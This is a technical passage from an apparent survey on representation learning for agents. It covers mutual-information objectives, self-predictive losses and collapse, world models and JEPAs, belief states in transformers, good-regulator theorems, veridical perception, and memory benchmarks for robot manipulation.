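What remains is the part that depends on training. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, studied it in a simplified setting where the agent sees a Markov state s and an encoder compresses it into z. They compared three popular objectives, each a form of mutual information:

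I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about it in bits, and H(X | Y) is what remains of that uncertainty once Y is known. The objectives are:

- forward: I(zₜ₊₁; zₜ, aₜ), how well the representation and the action together predict the next representation
- state-only: I(zₜ₊ₖ; zₜ), the same without the action, for a step k ahead
- inverse: I(aₜ; zₜ₊ₖ | zₜ), how well two representations reveal the action taken at the first of them.

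Only the forward objective guarantees a sufficient state. Rakelly and colleagues proved that every representation that maximises it is Q*-sufficient for any reward that depends only on the state. The proof starts from the fact that a representation z can't contain more information about the future than the state s does, so keeping all of s maximises the objective. Any other representation that maximises it must predict the next state as well as s does. Later rewards depend on s and the action a only through the next state, so each action has the same value given z as given s.

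Without the restriction on the reward, the forward objective can fail to produce a sufficient state. Suppose a light turns red or green at random at every step, and the agent earns a reward for pressing the matching button. The light doesn't help to predict the next state, so a representation can drop it and still maximise the forward objective, but the agent would then have to guess which button to press.

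The state-only objective fails in a world of four states. The agent moves from s₀ or s₃ to s₁ or s₂, then back to s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives a reward, and the agent needs a different action to reach it from s₀ than from s₃. When the recorded actions are random, s₀ and s₃ lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, so an encoder trained on this objective may merge them. The agent then can't tell which action leads to the reward.

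| Representation | State-only objective | Forward objective |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| s₀ and s₃ merged | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 |

Merging makes the next representation less varied and easier to predict by equal amounts, so the state-only score doesn't change. The forward score falls, because the same action now has two possible outcomes. A policy computed from the merged representation earned a return of 0.5 instead of the optimal 1.0.

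The inverse objective fails for another reason. In a second small example, the agent reaches the reward by taking action a₀ from s₀ or action a₁ from s₁. If an encoder merges s₀ and s₁, the agent's action can still be identified because the two actions end in different places. The objective is therefore at its maximum, but the return is again 0.5 instead of 1.0. Adding prediction of the present reward does not help, since s₀ and s₁ give the same reward. An information state avoids this failure because it must also predict its own next value.

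The inverse objective can drop anything the agent doesn't control. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a car waiting at a traffic light. The driver needs to know the light's colour to decide what to do, but the objective can ignore it because it doesn't help infer which action the driver took.

### Catching fruit

These counterexamples show that an objective allows a bad representation, but training may not find one. An encoder that keeps the whole state also maximises all three objectives. Rakelly and colleagues tested what happens in practice using a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 steps of random play, trained an image encoder with each objective, froze the encoder, and trained an agent on its output.

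With the inverse objective, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a lower score. A separate network trained to predict the fruit's position from z made large errors, as the theory suggests, because the paddle doesn't control the fruit. But a penalty on the amount of information in z, added so that the encoder wouldn't simply keep the whole image, also contributed to these errors.

The state-only encoder failed even without such a penalty. In a second version of the game, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit, and a single action opens or closes it. Past states don't help predict whether the gripper will be open, so the encoder can ignore the gripper. Predicting the gripper's state from z worked no better than chance. The agent learned to move under the fruit and then open or close the gripper at random.

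The forward objective worked in both games. It also worked when the background was filled with ten coloured circles that changed position at random every step. The weaker objectives did even worse than without the circles, and an agent trained directly from images on reward also did poorly. Results were similar when the circles bounced around the screen, but Rakelly and colleagues warn that because this motion is predictable, an encoder with little capacity might represent the circles and leave out the fruit.

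They also trained networks to copy the optimal action values from each frozen representation. The average error was about the same for good and bad encoders, yet the resulting policies differed greatly. This can happen because, as Meng and colleagues explain, an error changes the choice between two actions only if it is at least as large as the true difference between their values. The average error can be small even when there are large errors in the few states where the choice matters.

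### Self-prediction and collapse

Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so many agents use a simpler loss. A second network g predicts the next representation, and training reduces the squared error:

L = E[ ‖g(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖² ].

Self-predictive training optimizes a representation to predict its own next value. It resembles the forward objective without the term H(zₜ₊₁), which is larger when the representation distinguishes more situations. Without that term, the easiest way to reach zero loss is to make the representation constant and therefore perfectly predictable, a failure known as collapse.

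The common remedy is to stop the gradient at the target. When the training algorithm adjusts the encoder, it treats zₜ₊₁ as a fixed number, although the same encoder produced it. A small example shows why this helps. Let the agent see x, which is +1 or −1 and stays the same from one step to the next 80 per cent of the time. The encoder multiplies x by a weight w, and the predictor multiplies the result by 0.6, which is the best it can do whatever w is. The loss is

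E[ (0.6wx − wx′)² ] = 0.64w².

Ordinary training reduces this by shrinking w. With a step size of 0.1, w loses 13 per cent at every update and is at 6 per cent of its starting value after 20. The predictions are no better than before, only smaller. If the algorithm treats wx′ as fixed, the gradient for w is

2 E[ (0.6wx − wx′) · 0.6x ] = 1.2w(0.6 − 0.6) = 0,

and w stays where it is.

Ni and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear networks that read a fixed window of history. If the predictor is always optimal, an encoder that starts with several independent features can't shrink or merge them. The theorem doesn't cover the non-linear networks that agents use, and it doesn't show that the features are useful.

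The experiments partly agree with the theorem. On simulated walking bodies, encoders trained without stopping the gradient lost many of their 50 independent dimensions and earned less reward. Stopping the gradient reduced both losses. On small grid worlds with hidden state, the encoder still lost dimensions when the gradient was stopped. It kept them only when the target was computed with a slowly moving average of its past weights, a difference the theorem does not predict.

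Self-predictive training also needs to be combined with something that ties z to the reward. Ni and colleagues showed that Q-learning can do this without a separate reward model. If z predicts its own next value and gives the correct optimal action values, the expected reward follows from them:

E[r | z, a] = Q(z, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q(z′, a′) ].

A designer can make an ordinary agent self-predictive by adding only the self-predictive loss. Replacing that loss with one for predicting the next observation gives an observation-predictive agent, and removing it gives an agent that learns from reward alone. Ni and colleagues compared all three this way, keeping the rest of the agent the same.

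One set of tests added 16 to 256 random numbers to each observation of the walking bodies. As the noise grew, observation prediction got worse much faster than self-prediction, because it was trained to predict the random numbers, which are unpredictable. The agent trained on reward alone did worse than either, which surprised the researchers because it had no need to predict the noise. With 128 random numbers, all three methods did badly on a four-legged body called Ant.

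The ranking of objectives changed on 20 grid-world tasks with hidden state, where the agent sees a small area around it and earns nothing until it succeeds. Observation prediction did best, followed by self-prediction and then reward alone. The observations are clean and the worlds deterministic, so there is little irrelevant detail to predict. Each observation also contains 147 numbers to learn from, while the reward is almost always zero. Reward alone can produce a Q*-sufficient representation in principle, but here it gives the encoder hardly any information until the agent succeeds.

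### Reconstructing the picture

Many agents use a related loss, which penalises the difference between the current image and a reconstruction that a decoder network makes from z. This prevents z from collapsing to a constant, because a constant can't reproduce varied images. The best known are the Dreamer agents, which learn a world model (a network that predicts what will follow from each action) and practise inside it. The model has a recurrent memory, so it can handle hidden state.

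But the penalty weights all pixels equally. In a 64 by 64 image, a target three pixels wide and high covers 9 of 4,096 pixels, or about 0.2 per cent. Leaving it out adds almost nothing to the penalty, while a slightly wrong background may add far more. Even a perfect reconstruction can lack information the agent needs. At the T-maze junction, z can reproduce the image perfectly without containing the colour of the start square, which is one reason Dreamer also learns to predict rewards.

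Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested this with five control tasks in which they shrank the objects that matter, for example a ball to one-twelfth of its usual size. They replaced Dreamer's decoder with a loss on the correlations between a projection of z and the encoded image:

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between feature i of one and feature j of the other, and α is a small weight. The first sum is low when matching features agree, and the second is low when different features don't repeat each other. A constant z correlates with nothing, so every term of the first sum penalises it. The new agent scored far higher than Dreamer on the small-object tasks and about the same on standard ones, and it trained 1.59 times as fast as the paper's own version of Dreamer. Many methods prevent collapse by randomly shifting the images during training.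 Adding such shifts here lowered the scores on the small-object tasks, perhaps because they blur the few pixels that matter.

An objective that doesn't reconstruct pixels can also match one that does in a harder world. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) used Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which the agent sees only part of the map. It removed Dreamer's decoder and trained the agent's memory to predict the next encoded image, with the gradient stopped at the target. All the agents below also learned to predict rewards.

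| What the agent learns to predict | Crafter score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Next encoded image (Dreamer-CDP) | 16.2% | 9.8 |
| Pixels (Dreamer) | 14.5% | 11.7 |
| Actions and values (MuDreamer) | 7.3% | 5.6 |
| None of these | 3.2% | not given |

The Crafter score gives extra weight to rare achievements. The difference between the first two scores could easily be chance (p = 0.10), and Dreamer collected more total reward, so the new method at best matched it. The lower rows show that rewards were not enough to train a useful memory when the model predicted neither pixels nor encoded images. Predicting actions helped only a little, as one would expect from the inverse counterexample, though Hauri and Zenke attribute this to actions carrying a weak signal in Crafter.

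### When the detail moves

The usual argument for predicting representations instead of pixels is that predicting pixels forces a model to spend capacity on texture and lighting. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) calls this the central idea of joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict encoded observations and have no decoder. Several 2026 experiments show that removing the decoder does not solve the problem by itself.

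Moving or static distractions can still dominate the representation. *CF-JEPA* (2026) measures how many directions of its representation a model uses on a simulated reaching task. With distractors, that number fell by a factor of 21.5 in one earlier model, and another model collapsed completely. It fell by a factor of 3.3 in the proposed model, which separates what the agent controls from what it doesn't. *MotionJEPA* (2026) reports that representations collapse onto slow and static features, and argues that better settings can't fix this because those features are the easiest to predict. In *Flow-JEPA* (Huo, Song and Luo, 2026), patches of visual noise lowered a JEPA model's success rate from 86 to 67 per cent. The paper's own version, which learns to recover clean future representations from noisy ones, succeeded 92 per cent of the time without the noise and 86 per cent with it.

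*Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) concludes that reconstruction can waste capacity on irrelevant variation but can also sharpen the encoding of variables that matter. In the paper's experiment, a modified autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it) outperformed a JEPA.

The two kinds of prediction may also work better together. Liu and colleagues trained one agent with both on 28 simulated control tasks, where the maximum score is 1,000. It averaged 626, compared with 615 without observation prediction and 608 without self-prediction. These differences are small, but they are much larger when each score is divided by that of an older agent: 5.05 with both, 4.29 without observation prediction and 2.62 without self-prediction. Dividing the scores this way gives great weight to the hardest tasks, where the older agent scored almost nothing. On one of them, the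 full agent scored 15 points against 2, though neither agent could really walk.

How the two losses enter the network matters about as much as which losses the designer picks. When Liu and colleagues applied the self-predictive loss directly to the shared representation, without a small adapter layer on either side, the average fell to 597, lower than with no self-prediction. Their agent sees only three frames, so these results concern what to extract from a short window and don't address what to remember over a long one.

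## Must a good state for action be a true picture?

An agent can act perfectly with a poor picture of the world, and an excellent picture doesn't guarantee that it will act well. Ground truth is the actual state s, regardless of what the agent observes or believes. A representation z is a true picture to the extent that one could recover s from it. Whether z is sufficient for control also depends on the reward.

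Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one of two bays, and its world consists of ten independent yes-or-no facts: which bay is correct, and whether each of nine lamps is on. The robot gets a reward of 1 for the correct bay and 0 for the other. A representation that keeps only the correct bay merges all 512 arrangements of the lamps and holds one bit out of ten, but the robot delivers correctly every time. A representation that keeps only the lamps is right about nine of the ten facts, but the robot has to guess the bay and earns ½ on average. If the reward were for switching off the lamps, the second representation would be better.

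Both representations leave facts out, but neither contains a falsehood. A representation that does contain one can also be good enough to act on. If the robot remembers the bay but wrongly believes that every lamp is on, it still delivers every parcel.

### What recurrent agents remember

These representations are designed by hand. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, measured what networks store when they learn from reward alone. They trained Q-learning agents with five types of recurrent network on T-mazes and on a mountain where the agent senses only its approximate altitude. Because they knew how each environment worked, they could compute or approximate the correct belief b at every step. They used a separate network to estimate the mutual information I(z; b) between the agent's memory z and the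 belief b.

Return and the networks' information about the belief rose together during training. Their correlation was 0.82 in a T-maze with a corridor of length 50, and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other settings. In the length-50 maze, no network with less than 5 bits of this information reached the best possible return.

An agent can solve a T-maze by remembering one bit, but Q-learning also needs the agent's position, because the discounted action values depend on it. In a maze with 51 positions, the position takes log₂ 51 ≈ 5.7 bits and the goal's side takes one more, for a total of 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating these values generally requires more information than acting optimally does.

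They also added variables that drift at random and have no effect on the reward, which the agent observes with some noise. During training, the memory came to hold more information about the relevant part of the belief and less about the irrelevant part. Both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. In a later talk, *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future* (2023), Lambrechts said that the network does not encode the irrelevant belief. The measurements don't support a claim that strong, because the information decreased but did not vanish. With four irrelevant variables, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze, because there is much more to know about the four variables. Training on reward does not directly push a network to discard irrelevant information unless that information interferes with earning reward.

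### Networks trained to predict

There is stronger reason to expect a network to track the belief when it is trained to predict its observations. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from a hidden Markov model, a random source with hidden states and no actions. One of their sources shows why predicting later symbols requires remembering more than the forecast for the next one. It emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the 0 was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either sequence, but the symbol after that is certain to be 0 after 01 and has a three-in-four chance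 of being 1 after 10.

To look for beliefs, they used a linear probe, which tries to reconstruct each probability in the belief as a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. They tested a source with 36 possible beliefs, many of which give the same next forecast. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect), but matched distances between next forecasts much less closely (R² = 0.31). The last layer, which only has to produce the next forecast, did not contain the full belief, but they recovered it by combining all the layers.

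Later work has extended this. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm that attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer read earlier positions, uses to update beliefs in a restricted form. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) trained a transformer on two sources that influence each other, and probes recovered the belief about each source almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

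Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, moved from toy networks to six openly available language models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 sources, most of them newly designed and so unlikely to be in its training data. The best probes for each combination of model and source had an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds, so they also edited the part of the activations that the probe identified. Substituting an unrelated belief made the model's predictions much worse, while their other edits left them about as good as before.

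Balcells and colleagues report two results that call for caution in interpreting probes. First, probes could often decode beliefs belonging to a different version of the source, and more accurately than the similarity between the two sets of beliefs would explain, so some of what probes pick up is general information about the sequence. Second, most models' inner layers contained enough information to predict better than the models did. The main model typically predicted about as well as a rule based on the last three to five symbols. The researchers had also chosen the sources because the models predicted them well.

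The result is weaker in text that looks natural. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid an eight-state variable in such text and trained a model on it. A probe on the model's best layer gave an R² of 0.49. The state the probe rated most probable was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer.

All these networks learned to predict, and a belief is the natural summary for that task. The results show that training often produces a belief when the objective calls for one, but not that an agent needs one to act well.

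### Does good control require a model?

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System," a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, proves a much weaker theorem than its title claims. A regulator is anything that keeps a system within bounds, such as a thermostat. The title's claim implies that a good state for action must be a true picture, and it had a wide influence on control theory and cognitive science.

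Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that Conant and Ashby's theorem covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. The theorem also uses the word "model" in a very weak sense. According to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, the theorem shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby then count that policy as the model, even though it could take the same action in every state and so would hardly be a model of anything.

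Virgo and colleagues prove a version that does cover every good regulator. They fix a set of good joint states of agent and environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is some set of these states that the system never leaves once inside. An observer can then treat each internal state of the agent as a belief about which environment states are possible, and these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings come in.

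The theorem needs few assumptions, but its conclusion is weak. The observer attributes the beliefs to the agent, and a different observer might attribute others. The beliefs may also be trivial. An agent with a single internal state can have only one belief, which never changes, roughly that the world is somewhere in the safe region. Simple robots that do their job with no visible model are therefore only apparent counterexamples, but this is because a belief this trivial counts as a model.

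### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion by requiring more of the agent. It has to achieve many different goals in the same world, each a sequence of up to n subgoals such as "reach this state, then take that action". For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then work out how the world behaves from the agent's choices alone.

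Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with probability 0.35, and a researcher who doesn't know this number wants to infer it from the agent's choices. The researcher repeatedly offers the agent two goals, changing a number k each time. The first goal requires the agent to start with action a, and then at most k of its next 20 pulls must open the door. The second requires it to start with action b, and then more than k of the pulls must open the door. With k = 6, the first goal has a 42 per cent chance of success, so a perfect agent starts with b. With k = 7, the chance is 60 per cent, so it starts with a. From this switch, the researcher can conclude that the probability is around 6/20 or 7/20.

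In general, if P is the true probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and P̂ is the estimate extracted from the agent's choices, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.075. To make this bound ten times smaller, the agent has to manage goals about a hundred times as long. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the same n and δ give a bound of 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about rare events.

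The theorem assumes that the agent fully observes the state s, in a finite world whose rules don't change and where it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes a deterministic policy. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an agent would work out s from a camera image. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables. They also caution that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

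Short-sighted agents are an exception. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must achieve immediately after its first action, its choices provably put no useful limits on the probabilities, so no method could recover them from those choices. The theorem also does not cover agents with one fixed reward. The T-maze agent with one bit of memory, for example, turns the correct way every time but could not follow an instruction to walk to the third square and back.

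In experiments, the method worked even when agents broke the assumptions. In a random world with 20 states and five actions, every agent failed some goals completely, but the average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the assumptions of full observation and a deterministic policy. The failure rate δ must now be below ½, because an agent that chose between the two bets by tossing a coin would reveal nothing. The result holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent.

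The test goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach s and try action a as often as the goal requires. It needs knowledge only for its first choice, when it picks the likelier bet. Such an agent has a model of how the world changes but does not know where it is, and it may achieve a goal without knowing that it has.

Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations rather than to states. When every observation is the same, an agent can be optimal for all such goals without having any information about the states. Penalising slowness might also undo the result. So there is still no theorem that a competent agent must have an accurate picture of the current hidden state.

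### Useful perception and true perception

Researchers who study evolution have a similar dispute about whether natural selection favours accurate senses. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that it does not in general, because selection responds only to fitness, which depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing, as well as on the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, whose icons are useful because they hide what happens inside the machine. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) presents a theorem that a strategy of seeking the highest expected payoff, without trying to estimate the true state, beats one that estimates it.

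In the tiger problem, the agent that acted on its single best guess about the state was a simple case of this. But it failed because it discarded its uncertainty, not because it tried to represent the state truthfully. A correct belief is both truthful and sufficient for control. An agent has to trade truth against usefulness mainly when it can represent only a few distinctions.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) discusses a frog that lays its eggs in pools of moderate salinity. In one of the paper's example functions, with salinity levels numbered from 1 to 11, the payoffs for laying eggs are 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0. The frog has only two percepts, red and green. It chooses the better colour for its purpose and picks a pool of that colour at random.

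If green means levels 4 to 8, the frog can't tell very fresh water from very salty water, but it earns 17.6 on average. If the colours instead preserve the order, with red for levels 1 to 6 and green for the rest, the frog has a more accurate percept but earns only 11.

Now suppose the frog also eats freshwater larvae, with payoffs that fall steadily from 20 at level 1 to 0 at level 11. The table adds a third frog with one more percept.

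| What the frog can distinguish | Eggs | Food | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle levels from both ends | 17.6 | 10.0 | 13.8 |
| Lower levels from higher ones | 11.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| Low (1–3), middle (4–8) and high (9–11) | 17.6 | 18.0 | 17.8 |

The percept tuned to eggs does no better than a random choice at finding food. It still narrowly outperforms the more accurate percept if both goals matter equally, but does worse once food accounts for more than about 57 per cent of the decisions. Adding a second goal therefore favours the more accurate percept, but does not always make it the better one. With three percepts, the frog does well at both tasks.

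Berke and colleagues simulated the evolution of such two-colour percepts over 1,500 generations, with 1,000 runs for each number of goals. Each agent knew which goal applied but had to use the same percepts for all of them. With one goal, an order-preserving percept became the most common in 8 per cent of runs. That share rose to 12 per cent with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97 per cent with 2,000.

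However, their standard of truth is low. A percept counts as "veridical" if it preserves order, so a frog that sees only "lower" and "higher" meets the standard even though it merges five or six levels into each colour. The simulations also assume that perception can't change with the goal. The argument is stated as conditional on this assumption because psychologists disagree about how far it is true of people.

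On Hoffman's side, *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* raises a deeper objection. It argues that observers make physical measurements and describe them with concepts taken from perception. A match between perception and measurement would then be a match between two kinds of experience, not between experience and the world. The objection may matter for human knowledge, but it has little force in a simulation, where the programmer has written down the state and can compare it directly with the agent's representation.

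### What more goals add

Hoffman and Singh also doubted that more goals would make perception more truthful, and left the question open until someone had worked out a detailed model. Part of the answer follows from the definition of sufficiency. Let G be a set of rewards, and let F(G) be all the representations that are sufficient for control for every reward in G. If G′ contains G and perhaps more, a representation that works for all of G′ also works for all of G:

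G ⊆ G′ implies F(G′) ⊆ F(G).

Adding a reward can rule out representations that worked before, but it can't make any new ones work. The smallest representation that works therefore either stays the same size or grows.

Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, works out which states may share a representation when the agent has to estimate the payoff f(s) for tasks drawn from some distribution. The distance between two states is the average squared difference between their payoffs:

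σ²(s, s′) = E[(f(s) − f(s′))²].

Merging two states causes no error in estimating payoffs if σ² = 0. Otherwise, some task that occurs with positive probability gives the two states different payoffs, so an agent that merges them must sometimes estimate a payoff wrongly. Adding a task can raise σ² above zero, but adding more tasks cannot bring it back to zero. The frog's egg payoffs take six different values, so six percepts are enough to estimate them exactly. When food is added, no two of the eleven levels have the same payoffs for both eggs and food, so the frog needs eleven percepts.

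This supports Berke and colleagues only within limits, because adding goals preserves only the distinctions that at least one goal depends on. If the frog had a thousand goals that all concerned salinity, it would still have no reason to notice the colour of the mud. Dalla Riva therefore calls the result "ecological" veridicality, meaning accuracy about whatever the organism's tasks require.

The number of goals is also a poor measure of how much detail a representation needs. If a single task gives every state a different payoff, a representation must distinguish every state to estimate those payoffs exactly. A π*-sufficient representation may need far less detail, because it can merge states that have different payoffs but the same best action.

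When an agent can't represent every distinction, adding one for a new goal may mean losing one that an old goal needs. A frog with only two percepts that switches from "middle or ends" to "lower or higher" gets better at finding food, but it can no longer recognise the best water for its eggs. The argument from sufficiency still holds, but no representation with two percepts is sufficient for both goals, so the frog has to settle for the best compromise.

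What an agent needs to remember also depends on when it learns its goal. Suppose the start square of a T-maze shows a colour and a shape that vary independently. The colour determines the correct turn for one goal, and the shape determines it for the other. An agent that learns its goal at the start can work out which way to turn and remember only that, which takes one bit, but an agent that learns its goal at the junction has to remember both the colour and the shape, which takes two. Changing goals therefore make an accurate picture more useful when the agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what it will need. An agent that can look again after learning its goal has much less need for one.

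### What an agent's success reveals

If a policy based on z is optimal, then z is sufficient for control. This is true by definition, as Lambrechts notes in the 2023 talk, but it applies only to the reward being optimized and the situations the agent meets. It also assumes that the agent really succeeded, and an evaluator who sees only how the result looks may misjudge that.

Success can also put a number on what the agent must know. In the T-maze, an agent that turns the right way with probability q must have at least

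1 − H(q) bits

of information about the goal's side when it chooses, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). For q = 0.9 this is 0.53 bits, and for q = 1 it is one full bit. The information need not be in the network's memory, because an agent can also store a fact in its pose or its time of arrival. Anything a probe finds beyond that one bit, such as the position in the corridor, may be there because of how the agent learned, and its success is no evidence that it needed it.

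We can learn even less about an agent's state from its failures than from its successes. The language models that Balcells and colleagues tested held information that would have improved their predictions, but they did not fully use it. An agent may also have the right belief and plan badly.

Good performance on many goals is stronger evidence than good performance on one. When all the goals depend on the same hidden fact in different ways, an agent that keeps succeeding must have access to that fact. But two delivery robots can perform equally well on a single goal even if only one of them has stored which lamps are on. To test for this, a researcher could freeze each robot's memory after it has seen the room, hide the lamps, and train a new policy to report from that memory which ones were on. If the new policy does better than chance on rooms it wasn't trained on, the memory must contain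 some information about the lamps. If it does no better than chance, the memory may still contain that information in a form the policy didn't learn to read.

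## When do camera images mislead a robot?

Most robots that handle objects act on camera images. An image shows only the surfaces facing the camera at one moment, so it always leaves out part of the state. As in the T-maze, this is a problem only if the missing part affects which action is best and the robot can't get it from another sensor or from its past observations and actions.

### What an image leaves out

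Objects can hide other objects from a camera, so a closed drawer looks the same whether or not the keys are inside. In *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (Shah, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot has to put a given number of chip packets in a drawer, where each packet drops out of sight.

A single image also lacks depth. The height of an object in the picture is

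height in the image = focal length × true height / distance,

so a 10 cm cup half a metre away looks as tall as a 20 cm cup at one metre. A robot that knows the size of the cup can work out the distance. Otherwise it needs a second camera or a depth sensor. *Remember what you did?* (2026) reports that a rival policy with one fixed camera and no depth readings had trouble grasping small parts such as the handles of covers. The same ambiguity can fool a person who watches through one camera, as happened with a simulated hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

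Contact forces often leave no visible trace. In tasks from *Remember what you did?*, a robot must find which of three tracks has low friction, which of three doors is unlocked, or which of three holes accepts a peg to its full depth. The options look identical until the robot tries them, and a failed attempt can leave the scene looking as it did before. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) gives the example of an object whose mass is off-centre. The robot can detect this while lifting the object, but not by looking at it after putting it down.

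One frame doesn't show speed either. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that one image from a car's forward-facing camera doesn't show how fast the vehicles ahead are moving or whether there are vehicles alongside.

Finally, an image may not show what the robot has already done. *Chronos* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a cup, inspects it and puts it back. The images before and after are almost identical, but the robot should do different things next. In a table-wiping task from *Resolving State Ambiguity in Robot Manipulation via Adaptive Working Memory Recoding* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), the arm passes the right-hand side of the table three times in about seven seconds: to start the first wipe, to start the second, and to return the sponge.

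A second camera can supply depth and a few frames can supply speed, but the robot needs a much longer memory to keep track of failed attempts and completed wipes. Most policies don't have one. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *BPP* that the best-performing manipulation policies typically use only the current observation, and Zhou and colleagues add that many others use only a short window of observations.

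### Fifteen tasks that need a memory

In September 2026, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation*, introduced HIDE, a set of 15 simulated tasks in which similar images require different actions. A task qualifies if two histories h and h′ can end in observations o and o′ such that

d(o, o′) ≤ ε and π*(· | h, g) ≠ π*(· | h′, g).

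Here d measures the difference between two observations, ε is a small tolerance, g is the instruction and π* is the best policy. The first condition is that the two situations look alike, and the second is that they require different actions. The hidden parts of their states must also differ. Aliasing of this kind hurts performance. A long task or a hidden object isn't enough by itself to meet these conditions.

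HIDE has five tasks in each of three categories. In the counting tasks, the robot has to repeat an action, such as pressing a button, a set number of times. In the recall tasks, it needs information that is no longer visible. For example, it closes an open drawer, presses a button, and then has to reopen the same drawer. In the progress tasks, it has to know which steps it has finished, such as when it lifts blocks one by one to find a chip underneath. There were 100 demonstrations of each task for training and 25 test episodes.

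| Policy | Memory | Counting | Recall | Progress | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | no | 5.6% | 24.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | no | 6.4% | 49.6% | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| SAM2Act | no | 41.6% | 39.2% | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| SAM2Act+ | yes | 46.4% | 46.4% | 60.8% | 51.2% |
| SEEK | yes | 61.6% | 59.2% | 68.0% | 62.9% |

The first two are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn images and a written instruction into robot movements. SAM2Act works from a three-dimensional view of the scene, and SAM2Act+ adds a store of past visual features. Shi and colleagues designed SEEK by building on SAM2Act.

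The gap between π0.5 and SEEK exaggerates the benefit of memory, because the two also differ in how they perceive the scene and choose movements. SAM2Act, which has no memory, scored more than twice as high as two vision-language-action models with memory, which each scored about 18 per cent. Varying the length of SEEK's memory gives a fairer estimate. SEEK succeeded 46.7 per cent of the time with a memory length of zero and 62.9 per cent with six entries.

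Some of the tasks also seem to need less memory than their descriptions suggest. SAM2Act succeeded in all 25 episodes of a task in which the robot throws away rubbish and wipes the desk. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 24 of 25 episodes of a task in which the robot weighs a pepper and then puts it in the container it didn't come from. Guessing the container would succeed only about half the time, so the images or the robot's pose probably still contained a clue.

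### Which memory helps with which task

SEEK uses three kinds of memory. A window holds the six most recent entries, each combining visual features with the place the robot was aiming for. A retrieval step adds the older entry that looks most like the present scene. A counter advances whenever the network predicts that the robot has finished a stage, a prediction it learns to make from labelled demonstrations.

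Shi and colleagues added these one at a time. The counter helped most with counting, raising success by 14.0 percentage points. The window then helped most with progress (12.0 points), and the retrieved entry with recall (11.6 points). When they tried each kind alone, each was again the best of the three in its own category. This makes sense because a picture that looks the same after every press doesn't show how many presses there have been, and a recent window eventually no longer shows which drawer was open at the start.

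The largest gains on single tasks were in swapping two rings between pegs and reopening a drawer. On the ring task, SAM2Act succeeded in 16 per cent of episodes, SAM2Act+ in 72 per cent and SEEK in 92 per cent. On the drawer task, the figures were 52, 72 and 100 per cent.

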